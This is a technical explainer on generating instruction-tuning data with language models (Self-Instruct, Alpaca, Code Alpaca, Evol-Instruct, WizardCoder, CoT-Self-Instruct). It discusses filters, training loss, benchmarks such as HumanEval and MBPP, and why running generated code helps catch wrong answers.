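# Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct: generating instruction data with language models, and checking whether the answers are right

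## Instruction data, and what it means to check it by running it

Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but often fails to follow requests. Wang, Kordi and colleagues found in *Self-Instruct* (2022) that GPT-3 at this stage mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, a later and much shorter stage in which they train the model on tasks paired with answers until it produces answers of that kind.

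Self-Instruct (2022) and Evol-Instruct (2023) use a language model to write those tasks and answers. Self-Instruct starts with a small set of tasks written by people and generates many more, and Evol-Instruct rewrites existing tasks into harder ones. In their original form, neither method tests whether the answers are right, by running them or otherwise. Later researchers added such tests, especially for programming tasks, where a computer can run the answer.

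### What training on a pair does

A training example, or task-answer pair, has up to three parts: an instruction I ("translate this sentence into French"), an input X (the sentence) and an answer Y. Wang and colleagues let X be empty because the same task can be written with or without a separate input. In their example, "write an essay about school safety" needs no input, while "write an essay about the following topic" needs "school safety" as its input.

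Training raises the probability that the model gives to Y when I and X come before it. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the standard loss, the number that training tries to make small. With $y_{i,j}$ for the j-th token of the i-th stored answer, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |Y_i|}\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{|Y_i|} \log P\left(y_{i,j} \mid I_i, X_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,j-1}\right)$$

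P is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the task and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum includes only answer tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the task.

This formula contains only stored text and the probabilities the model assigns to it, with no term for whether Y is correct. If the stored answer to 7 times 8 is 54, training raises the probability of 54 by the same rule that would have raised the probability of 56.

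Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the same point in the terms of reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers of its own and a reward decides which ones to strengthen. Write x for the task, y\* for the stored answer and π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y. The gradient of the loss (the direction in which training moves the model, up to sign) is then

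$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y\mid x)}\;\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The middle factor is the reward, which is 1 if the model's answer matches the stored one token for token and 0 otherwise. So a correct program with a different variable name gets a reward of 0, and a wrong program gets 1 if it is the stored answer. The factor 1/π makes this somewhat worse, because it is largest when the model assigns the stored answer a low probability. A model that already favours the right answer will assign a low probability to a wrong one.

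Some proposed changes to the loss help a good deal. Wu and colleagues cancel the 1/π factor by multiplying each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for the standard loss. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on task tokens and answer tokens. The standard setting was rarely the best, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55% on average. But both methods still treat the stored answer as the target, so someone has to make sure the answers are correct before training starts.

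### Why models write the data

Writing instruction data by hand is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues note that inventing tasks takes creativity and solving them takes expertise, and that people tend to write mostly a few popular kinds of language task. *WizardLM* (2023), the paper that introduced Evol-Instruct, adds that people may struggle to write very complex instructions. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), by Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, describes a data set of five million generated programming pairs. It notes that human annotation gives good results for code but is often prohibitively expensive.

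The model that writes the data (the teacher model) can be the same one that is later trained on it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write some 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The teacher can also be a stronger model. For *Alpaca* (2023), researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 pairs for under $500, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on them.

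A stronger teacher model can pass on skills that the student lacks, along with its own mistakes. A model trained on its own output can learn the format of an answer and the habit of giving one, but any new information about which answers are right has to come from outside, for instance from running them as code.

### Three questions about a pair

Whether an instruction-answer pair is "good" depends on whether anyone can do the task, whether its wording determines what a right answer would be, and whether the stored answer is right. A failure on each of these needs a different remedy.

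A programming task might read, "Write a function `common(l1, l2)` that returns, in ascending order and without repeats, the elements that both lists contain." This task is feasible, but it becomes infeasible if the instruction tells the solver to read the two lists from an attached file and the pair contains no file, or if it demands both ascending order and the original order of the first list. No program can satisfy either version, so whatever the teacher model wrote as Y is wrong.

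Suppose instead that the instruction is only "Write a function that returns what two lists have in common." For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 3], either [1] or [1, 1] would fit that instruction.

Finally, keep the good instruction and pair it with this answer:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return list(set(sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)))
```

The code looks right but is wrong, because it sorts the shared elements and then puts them into a set, which removes repeats without keeping the order. ChatGPT made essentially this mistake on a benchmark problem, and Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) use it in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* to show how weak tests can miss a bug. The benchmark's own tests had results like [2, 3, 4], small integers that Python's sets happen to return in ascending order. When both input lists are [6, 8, 1], the order comes out wrong.

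An "inconsistent pair" is any pair whose answer does not follow its instruction, whether the fault lies in the instruction or the answer. Often, changing either one would fix the pair. For example, the buggy function above would be correct if the task accepted the elements in any order.

Unclear tasks are a practical problem, even in data that people wrote with care. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, who were told to write them concretely enough that nobody would need to ask for clarification. One task was to count the squares in a rectangle, with no size or grid specified. The researchers then edited a subset by hand to remove ambiguities and make the tests match the text. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, their model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%, so a fair share of the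 apparent wrong answers came from problems with the tasks.

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Akli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite clear programming tasks to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and five researchers checked the rewrites. Models' success rates were 20 to 40 percentage points lower on the rewritten tasks. The models were also poor at telling defective tasks from clear ones, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a teacher model can't be relied on to notice when its own tasks are unclear.

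*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most checking effort in mathematics goes into the answers and takes the questions for granted. A question that assumes a negative area, for example, has no correct answer. The paper defines a valid question as one that has clear conditions, contains no contradictions and can be solved. This definition combines clarity and feasibility, which is reasonable for discarding bad questions but less useful for repairing them, because a vague question needs a decision between readings, while an impossible one needs a missing piece added or a requirement dropped.

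A remedy for one fault may also not help with another. A new answer from the teacher may well fix the sorting bug, but no number of new answers will supply the missing file. For the vague task, a test whose expected output is [1] will fail a program that returns [1, 1], even though the program follows the instruction as written.

### Checking by running

Execution-based verification means running an answer, or a program that checks it, and judging the answer by the result. The usual tool is the unit test, a small program that calls the answer's code on a given input and compares the output with the expected output. For the task above, the unit test `assert common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]) == [1, 6, 8]` catches the bug.

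Comparing the text of an answer with that of a known good one works badly for programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured the overlap between generated programs and correct ones with BLEU, a standard score for such comparisons. Generated programs that behaved wrongly often scored higher than those that behaved correctly. Running the code avoids this problem but means executing programs that nobody has read, so Chen and colleagues used a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program cannot reach the host machine or the network.

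A reference solution is a worked solution stored with a task to show that the task can be solved. It can also supply the expected results for new tests, but this works only if the reference is right. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in the reference solutions of one widely used benchmark, affecting 11% of its problems. One defect was a missing pair of brackets that made a date-checking function reject the 31st of December.

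Rejection sampling means drawing several answers to the same task and keeping only those that pass a check. Chen and colleagues tested ways of choosing among answers from Codex-S, an early OpenAI code model. With one answer per problem, the model solved 37.7% of the problems. When they drew 100 answers per problem and chose the one the model was most confident in, measured by average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. When they used unit tests to choose, it solved 77.5%. This last figure is an upper limit because the same tests were used to choose and grade the answers, but most of the gain clearly came from running the code.

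Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade answers, when the answers cannot be run, and often for code too. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, had a model rate whether each program meets the requirements, has correct logic and handles edge cases. A judge can assess things that no test covers, but its grades can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports work in which every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments.

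Running an answer is a firmer check, but the result depends on the tests. An answer passes if it gives the expected output for the tested inputs. When one fails, it disagrees with the tests, and the tests may be wrong if a language model wrote both.

### What the benchmarks measure

The usual way to find out whether a data set is any good is to train a model on it and count how many programming problems the model then solves. The standard count is pass@1, the share of test problems that a model solves with a single answer. It belongs to a family, pass@k, in which a problem counts as solved if any of k answers passes all its tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging this over all problems:

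$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a problem with 50 passing answers out of 200 contributes 0.25. Many researchers skip the sampling and generate one answer per problem by always taking the most probable next token.

Work on instruction data often uses two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a short description, and the model has to write the rest. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 tasks written by crowdworkers, each with three tests and a reference solution. Both benchmarks measure whether a model can write short, self-contained functions,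 and neither covers large projects, essays or advice.

With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, so Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to catch them. They had ChatGPT propose around 30 difficult inputs per problem, altered those automatically to get about a thousand more, and compared each program's output with that of reference solutions they had rewritten. The average problem now has 764 tests. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and the scores of nearly every other model they tried fell too. MBPP+ extends MBPP in the same way, with 35 times as many tests according to the project's web page, EvalPlus' *Benchmarks*. The EvalPlus team later cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 because some of the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. They expect the same model to score about four points higher after that update.

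Kadam describes all four benchmarks as saturated (the best models score too close to the top for the results to separate them) and useful only for comparison with earlier work. HumanEval+ is also probably contaminated, meaning that its problems appear in newer models' training data. A high score on these benchmarks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a model programs well.

Benchmark scores can still be used to compare training sets. If researchers fine-tune the same base model on two data sets, any benchmark problems the base model had already seen help both fine-tuned models, so the gap between their scores mostly reflects the data. The comparison is unreliable if one of the data sets contains near-copies of benchmark problems, which is a real risk when a language model writes the tasks. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues removed instructions that shared word sequences with their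 benchmarks.

Small gaps between scores are weak evidence that one model is better, because a single HumanEval problem counts for 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues report that WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model trained on Evol-Instruct data for code, ties with ChatGPT on HumanEval and beats it on HumanEval+ by 64.6% to 63.4%, a lead of two problems.

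## Self-Instruct: from 175 seed tasks to 52,000

Wang and colleagues released Self-Instruct in December 2022 and designed it around GPT-3's existing ability to continue a pattern. At each step, GPT-3 receives a list of examples and fills in the last item.

### The algorithm

The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the 175 seed tasks. Each has an instruction and one instance, which is an answer plus any input the task needs. Of these, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a small set of labels such as "positive" and "negative", and the other 150 are open-ended. The seeds influence what GPT-3 writes about (programming seeds make programming tasks more likely) and give it examples of correct answers.

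To get new tasks, a program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier. Wang and colleagues include the generated ones for variety. The program numbers all eight under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and ends the list with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until it stops on its own, reaches the length limit or gets to Task 16, so one request yields up to seven new instructions.

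GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. Its prompt contains 31 labeled seed instructions, of which 12 are classification tasks and 19 are not. For example, "Select the oldest person from the list" counts as classification, but "Rank these countries by their population" does not.

For open-ended tasks, the prompt gives GPT-3 several complete seed tasks as examples, and GPT-3 then writes an input followed by an answer. One example, which calls for all the country names in a paragraph about a James Bond novel, wrongly includes "English", "German" and "Chinese" in its answer. The examples are the same every time, so this mistake is in the prompt for every open-ended task.

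The input-first order worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so most answers would have been "no error". A model could do well on such data by always giving that answer. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks, having GPT-3 list the possible labels and then write an input for each one. This balances the labels better, though GPT-3 can still fail to write an input that matches its label.

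In pseudocode, the whole method looks like this:

```
pool = the 175 seed instructions

# Write the tasks
repeat until the pool is large enough:
    examples = 6 random seed instructions
             + 2 random generated instructions, once there are any
    for each new instruction GPT-3 adds to the list of examples:
        if its ROUGE-L with every instruction in the pool is below 0.7
           and it passes the keyword and length filters:
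            add it to the pool

# Write the inputs and answers
for each generated instruction in the pool:
    if GPT-3 calls it a classification task:
        GPT-3 lists the labels, then writes an input for each
    else:
        GPT-3 writes an input if one is needed, then the answer
    discard duplicate, contradictory and malformed instances

fine-tune GPT-3 on the seed tasks and everything that is left
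```

Only instructions go back into the prompt for new tasks. A wrong answer therefore can't affect later tasks, but a muddled instruction that gets through the filters can become an example for generating more muddled instructions.

Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0.7 when generating instructions and 0 when generating instances. At 0, the model always takes the most probable next token. This is a reasonable way to get one answer, but it provides no second answer to the same question for comparison.

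### What the filters look at

The main filter removes instructions that are too similar to ones already in the pool. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest common subsequence of two texts: the longest run of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have m and n words and this subsequence has L words, then L/m and L/n are the shares of each text that it covers. ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of these shares:

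$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\cdot\frac{L}{m}\cdot\frac{L}{n}}{\frac{L}{m}+\frac{L}{n}} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

One of the seed tasks is "Sort the given list ascendingly." Suppose GPT-3 generates "Sort the given list descendingly." Both have five words, and their longest common subsequence is "sort the given list", so the score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. This is above the 0.7 threshold, so the filter rejects the new task even though it asks for the opposite order. "Arrange these numbers from smallest to largest" is the same task as the seed, but it shares no words with it, so it scores 0 and passes. The filter keeps the wording varied, but it is only a rough guide to whether the tasks themselves are different.

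The other filters are simpler. Wang and colleagues describe theirs in general terms, while the program that generated Alpaca's data, *generate_instruction.py* (2023), gives exact rules for similar filters. Here are the filters from both.

| What the filter removes | Method | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph" | Both | Particular words in the instruction |
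| Instructions that are too short or too long (in Alpaca, under 4 or over 150 words) | Both | Length of the instruction |
| Repeated instances | Self-Instruct | Whether the text is identical |
| Instances with the same input but different answers | Self-Instruct | Whether inputs match and answers differ |
| Answers that repeat the input | Self-Instruct | Whether answer and input match |
| Pairs without the three expected headings, and the last pair of a reply that hit the length limit | Alpaca | Layout, and why the reply ended |
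| Instructions that begin with "Write a program" | Alpaca | Opening words |
| Instructions that begin with punctuation or a character outside basic English text | Alpaca | First character |

The rule about identical inputs comes closest to testing an answer. If GPT-3 writes two instances of a multiplication task that both ask for 7 times 8, and answers 54 in one and 56 in the other, the program can detect the conflict without knowing which answer is right. If GPT-3 writes only the instance with the answer 54, there is no conflict to detect, so the wrong answer passes.

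The keyword filter is a rough test of whether a text-only model can do a task, since it can't look at a picture, for example. Alpaca's list has 18 entries, including "file", so it would catch a task that refers to a missing file, but it would also reject a valid request for a function that counts the lines in a file. "Plot" and "map" are on the list too, which rules out summarising the plot of a novel or explaining Python's `map` function.

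According to a comment in *generate_instruction.py*, the "Write a program" rule exists because the teacher model tended to put these words in front of existing instructions, which made it unclear whether the solver should write code or just give the result. The rule addresses this ambiguity only in instructions that open with those exact words. None of Alpaca's rules check the content of the answer. An empty answer would pass as long as its heading was there, and so would the list-comparing function that returns its results in the wrong order.

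### What came out, and what it did for GPT-3

The method turned 175 seeds into 52,445 instructions, 11,584 of them classification tasks, with 82,439 instances, at a cost of about $600. Instructions averaged 15.9 words and answers 18.9, and about 44% of the instances had no separate input. The instructions were fairly varied. When Wang and colleagues looked for the main verb and its object in each one, the 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the set. But they warn users that 46% of the data points may have problems.

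Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data cost another $338. The researchers varied the layout of the tasks, for example by sometimes leaving out the word "Input:", so that the model would not depend on one format. They then tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written definitions and reference answers. The test set had 119 tasks that were not in the training data, with 100 instances each. For each instance, the model saw only the task's definition and the input.

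The score was again ROUGE-L, this time between the model's answer and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on the generated data raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 scored slightly lower, 37.9, when trained instead on 50,000 examples from PromptSource, a public collection of instructions written by people.

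The 33-point gain probably overstates how much GPT-3 learned about the tasks. Untuned GPT-3 often kept writing when it should have stopped, which sharply lowers a ROUGE-L score. A correct one-word answer followed by 99 irrelevant words scores 2 × 1 / (100 + 1), or about 2 out of 100. T5-LM, an untuned model with 11 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 25.7 on the same test. The smaller model seems unlikely to have been that much better at language tasks, so a good part of GPT-3's gain may have come from learning to answer briefly and stop.

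Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 instructions closer to what users might ask, such as drafting emails and writing code. Two of the researchers rated the models' answers on a four-level scale without knowing which model had written each one. If the top two levels count as acceptable, the fine-tuned GPT-3 was 5% behind InstructGPT-001. The raters agreed well on what was acceptable, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), though both had helped to write the test. Some of the fine-tuned model's failures were obvious, such as returning the sentence "David wears a hat everyday" almost unchanged when asked to create alliteration with synonyms.

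Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on subsets of the data of different sizes. Ratings on the 252 instructions kept improving as the data grew, but the gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. On Super-NaturalInstructions, they levelled off after only a few hundred. A few hundred short examples can't teach many new skills, so this fits with the idea that the model was mostly learning the format of a task and its answer. It also helps explain why such faulty data worked at all. Wang and colleagues similarly note that most of the faulty examples were still in the right format or partly correct.

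In the other experiment, Self-Instruct kept all the tasks and inputs and had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003, rewrite every answer. GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better in the human evaluation. Since more than tripling the data from 16,000 instructions had added very little, the quality of the answers seems to have limited the model more than the number of instructions. The stronger model probably also wrote clearer and more useful answers, so the 10% doesn't measure correctness alone.

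These results are for a model from 2020, and the absolute scores no longer matter much. The experiment with rewritten answers had more influence on later work.

### Alpaca and Code Alpaca

In March 2023, Stanford CRFM used the stronger model from that experiment, which OpenAI called text-davinci-003, to write the tasks as well as the answers for Alpaca. The procedure started from the same 175 seeds but was simpler. In *generate_instruction.py*, each prompt shows three complete seed tasks, and the teacher model continues with a batch of new ones, writing instruction, input and answer together. New instructions must still pass the ROUGE-L filter, but they never appear as examples in later prompts.

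This cost much less per task, but it removed some safeguards. The program doesn't identify classification tasks or generate their outputs first, so it doesn't correct for the label bias that Wang and colleagues had found. A stronger teacher may have less of this bias. The program samples the whole reply at a default temperature of 1.0, so the stored answer is a random draw from the model's possible answers, whereas Self-Instruct built its answers from the most probable tokens.

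Stanford CRFM made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on the 52,000 pairs, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on the user-oriented instructions from Self-Instruct, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the researchers, who warned that the test was limited in scale and variety.

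Alpaca's ratings were nearly equal to those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, but the researchers reported that it often made up facts, even compared with that model. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which had not been true since 1974. Alpaca had picked up its teacher's style well, including the habit of giving short answers, and people comparing two fluent answers may not notice which one has the facts wrong.

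*Code Alpaca* (Chaudhary, 2023) applied the same procedure to programming. Chaudhary replaced the seeds with coding tasks and changed the prompt to ask for tasks about writing, editing and optimising code. For under $200, text-davinci-003 produced 20,000 pairs, about 40% of which included an input, such as a database query to correct. Chaudhary then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these pairs.

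Chaudhary's list of changes does not include running any of the 20,000 answers, and he had not yet evaluated the models when he released the data and training code. Anyone who trained on Code Alpaca relied on text-davinci-003 to write working code on the first try.

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) went back to having a model write its own data instead of using a stronger teacher, because a model like Alpaca depends indirectly on all the human feedback that went into its teacher. They used the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and added 20 prompts for types of question that such a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events or real-time information.

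These tasks are infeasible on purpose. To get sensible answers, Sun and colleagues gave the model 16 written principles and five worked examples. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant explains that its knowledge ends in 2021. An infeasible task can be useful training data if the stored answer explains why it is infeasible. But in ordinary Self-Instruct data, infeasible tasks are not marked, and the model usually answers them as if they were feasible.

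### Reasoning before writing the task

In the 2022 and 2023 methods, the model writes the new task straight away. Later models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, July 2025) changed the generation step to use this technique.

For mathematics and science, the prompt shows two seed questions and asks for a new one of similar difficulty whose answer is a single, easily checked value or choice. The model reasons about what makes the seeds good, plans a question, writes it and solves it step by step. Yu and colleagues suggest that solving a problem while constructing it can be easier than solving the finished problem, because the model still has the construction steps in its context. Similarly, a person who builds an equation around x = 3 already knows the solution.

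They tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the teacher, starting from 893 human-curated questions. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the version without instruction tuning. The model made 16 attempts at each question and received a reward when its final answer matched the stored one, regardless of how it worded the solution. A wrong stored answer still does harm, because training rewards the model for reaching it.

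The results below are for 5,000 generated questions per method, with no filtering. The first three benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| How the teacher wrote the data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on generated data | 67.4 | 10.6 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
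| No reasoning (ordinary Self-Instruct) | 74.5 | 9.8 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Reasoning for the answers only | 81.1 | 16.3 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
| Reasoning for questions and answers | 84.9 | 20.4 | 62.2 | 44.4 | 53.0 |

Reasoning raised the average by 10.3 points over ordinary Self-Instruct. About two-thirds of that (6.8 points) came from reasoning about the answers alone, and the other 3.5 from reasoning about the questions as well. As with GPT-3 in 2022, better answers to generated tasks made a large difference. The ordinary data did not help on AIME, the hardest of the three mathematics tests, where the score was 10.6 before training and 9.8 after. Wrong stored answers are an obvious possible explanation, but the table alone isn't enough to establish that.

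Reasoning makes the teacher's answer more likely to be correct, but the answer is still unchecked. If the teacher makes a mistake while solving its own question, the stored answer will contain that mistake. Yu and colleagues therefore filter the questions after generating them, which raises the scores further.

For open-ended requests, a different prompt has the model list what two seed instructions have in common, make a plan and then write a new instruction, but no answer. Yu and colleagues first sort the seeds into eight categories, such as writing, programming and business, because a prompt that mixes a story with a coding task can produce an unnatural instruction. They train Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers to the new instructions, using a reward model (a model trained to score answers) to decide which answers to favour. On two benchmarks graded by LLM judges, the trained model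 averaged 53.9 when the instructions were written with reasoning and 47.4 when they were written without it, again before any filtering. Training on instructions from real users gave 46.8.

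## Evol-Instruct: rewriting tasks to make them harder

Self-Instruct covers many subjects, but its tasks often need only a step or two, as Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues point out in *Genetic Instruct* (2024). In April 2023, researchers at Microsoft and Peking University proposed Evol-Instruct in *WizardLM* to generate harder tasks. They had ChatGPT rewrite an existing task to make it slightly harder, then repeated this on the result for several rounds.

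### The six operations

Each rewrite uses one of six prompts. Five make the existing task harder, and one replaces it.

| Operation | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more requirement |
| Deepen | Ask about the subject in more depth or breadth |
| Make concrete | Replace general terms with more specific ones |
| Add reasoning steps | Change a task that takes few steps so that it takes more |
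| Complicate the input | Add data such as a table, a formula or some code |
| Write a new task | Invent a rarer task in the same field, of similar length and difficulty |

The prompts for harder versions require a task that is "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT but that people can still understand and answer. They also limit the rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words. The *WizardLM* researchers wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a data set full of extremely complex tasks to make the trained model worse at everything else.

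In every round, a program picks one of the six prompts at random for each task. ChatGPT rewrites the task and then answers its own rewrite, at a temperature of 1 as in Alpaca. The program rejects the result if any of these is true:

1. ChatGPT compares the two versions and finds that the rewrite adds nothing.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the" and "of".
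4. The rewrite copies phrases from the prompt, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

When a rewritten task is rejected, the earlier version goes back into the pool and can be rewritten again in the next round. None of the rules tests whether an answer is right. The second rule comes closest to testing whether a task is possible, but it misses any impossible task that ChatGPT answers without apologising.

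The researchers ran four rounds on Alpaca's 52,000 tasks. Each task yields at most one rewrite per round, so the maximum was 4 × 52,000 = 208,000 rewrites, or 260,000 tasks including the originals. They ended up with about 250,000, so the rules rejected only around 10,000 rewrites, or 5%. They made 52,000 × 4 × 3 = 624,000 requests to ChatGPT, which is three per task in each round, presumably one each to rewrite the task, answer it and compare the versions.

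One operation in six replaces the task, so a task has a (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, chance of going through four rounds without being replaced. By the last round, roughly half the tasks were therefore only loosely connected to the Alpaca tasks they came from.

The paper illustrates the method with tasks that all descend from "1+1=?", and some of them are faulty. One asks "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?", which has no answer because sound can't travel through a vacuum. Another contains Python code that sets `x` to a random whole number and then asks for the value of `1/(math.sqrt(x) + x^2)`. The answer would depend on the random number, and the line stops with an error anyway, because `^` in Python compares the bits of whole numbers instead of raising to a power. Faults like these are probably common in the full data set, since they got into even a handful of published examples.

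### One task, three rewrites

The following invented series of rewrites, each within the word limit, shows how a sensible task can go wrong. Evol-Instruct starts with "Write a function `common(l1, l2)` that returns the elements that both lists contain."

| Round | Operation | Text added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add constraints | "Return them in ascending order, without repeats, and leave both of the input lists unchanged." |
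| 2 | Make concrete | "The elements are invoices from a web shop, each with a number, a date and an amount." |
| 3 | Add reasoning steps | "Count how often each shared invoice appears in the second list and return it that many times." |

The first rewrite improves the task. The original left open the order and how to handle repeats, while the rewrite has one right result for any two lists of numbers.

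After the second rewrite, "ascending order" is ambiguous because the solver could sort the invoices by number, date or amount. The requirement was clear when the elements were plain numbers, and the new sentence is clear on its own, but combining them creates the ambiguity.

The third rewrite contradicts the first, because if a shared invoice appears twice in the second list, the function has to return it both twice and only once. A few simple tests might miss this, since one program can meet both requirements when no invoice appears twice.

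ChatGPT receives the whole task each time and could detect the conflict between the two requirements, but the prompt includes only a general instruction that the result be reasonable. The most likely outcome is a fluent program that meets one requirement but not the other, and none of the four rules would filter it out.

### How people rated the trained model

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on 70,000 of the tasks and also called the resulting model WizardLM. They chose this number to match Vicuna, an open model trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Human raters compared the models on a test set that the researchers had built to include enough difficult tasks.

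The first version of *WizardLM* tested a 7-billion-parameter model, which the raters preferred to both Alpaca and Vicuna. Its win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's. It did worse against ChatGPT, winning 28.0% of the comparisons and losing 40.8%, but on the hardest tasks it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%.

That last result is odd, because ChatGPT wrote the answers that WizardLM learned from. Training on harder tasks may have taught WizardLM to give fuller answers to hard questions. But people are most likely to miss mistakes in answers to hard questions, so their preferences on those questions are weak evidence that WizardLM was right more often.

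The 2024 conference version of *WizardLM* used 13-billion-parameter models and a fairer comparison with Alpaca. The researchers expanded Alpaca's data to 70,000 tasks, replaced its answers with ChatGPT's and retrained the model. WizardLM still did better. This is good evidence that the rewritten tasks helped, since both models had the same amount of data and ChatGPT wrote the answers for both.

### WizardCoder: the version for programming

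Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, adapted the method to code. They started with the 20,000 unchecked pairs in Code Alpaca and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the tasks and answer them. They kept the operations for adding constraints and reasoning steps, dropped the one that writes a new task, and changed the rest to suit programming:

- Replace a common requirement with a rarer and more specific one.
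- Include a piece of wrong code "as a reference to increase misdirection".
- Demand a faster program or one that uses less memory, but not too often.

The idea of including wrong code came from research on attacks that fool code models. It can make a task usefully harder, because programmers often work with faulty code. But the prompt doesn't require a warning that the code is wrong, and without one, the task's description may contradict its "reference" code. Majumdar and colleagues later changed the prompt so that the task labels the code as wrong and asks for a correct solution. While building OpenCodeInstruct, Ahmad and colleagues discarded every task that contained Python code because these tasks were very noisy. They mainly blamed an Evol-Instruct operation for repairing code, most likely this one.

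Tests that only compare outputs don't show whether a program meets a demand for speed or low memory, so a slow program with correct outputs would pass.

After each round, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on all the data so far and measured its score on a separate set of programming problems. They stopped when the score fell. This process runs code only to grade the trained model. A lower score shows that a round of about 19,000 pairs did not help, but not which pairs were bad.

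The best results came after three rounds, when the data had grown to about 78,000 pairs. To test whether the gain came only from having more data, Luo and colleagues also trained models on each round separately.

| Training data | Pairs | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | 20,000 | 45.7 |
| Round 1 only | 18,800 | 56.1 |
| Round 2 only | 19,700 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 only | 19,300 | 54.3 |
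| Round 4 only | 19,000 | 51.2 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from more complex tasks, and they checked that the rewritten tasks had not become more similar to HumanEval's problems. But the table doesn't fully support their conclusion. If complexity were all that mattered, round 4 should have beaten round 1, but it scored 4.9 points lower. Faults may have built up with each rewrite, or the tasks may have become less useful for HumanEval's short problems.

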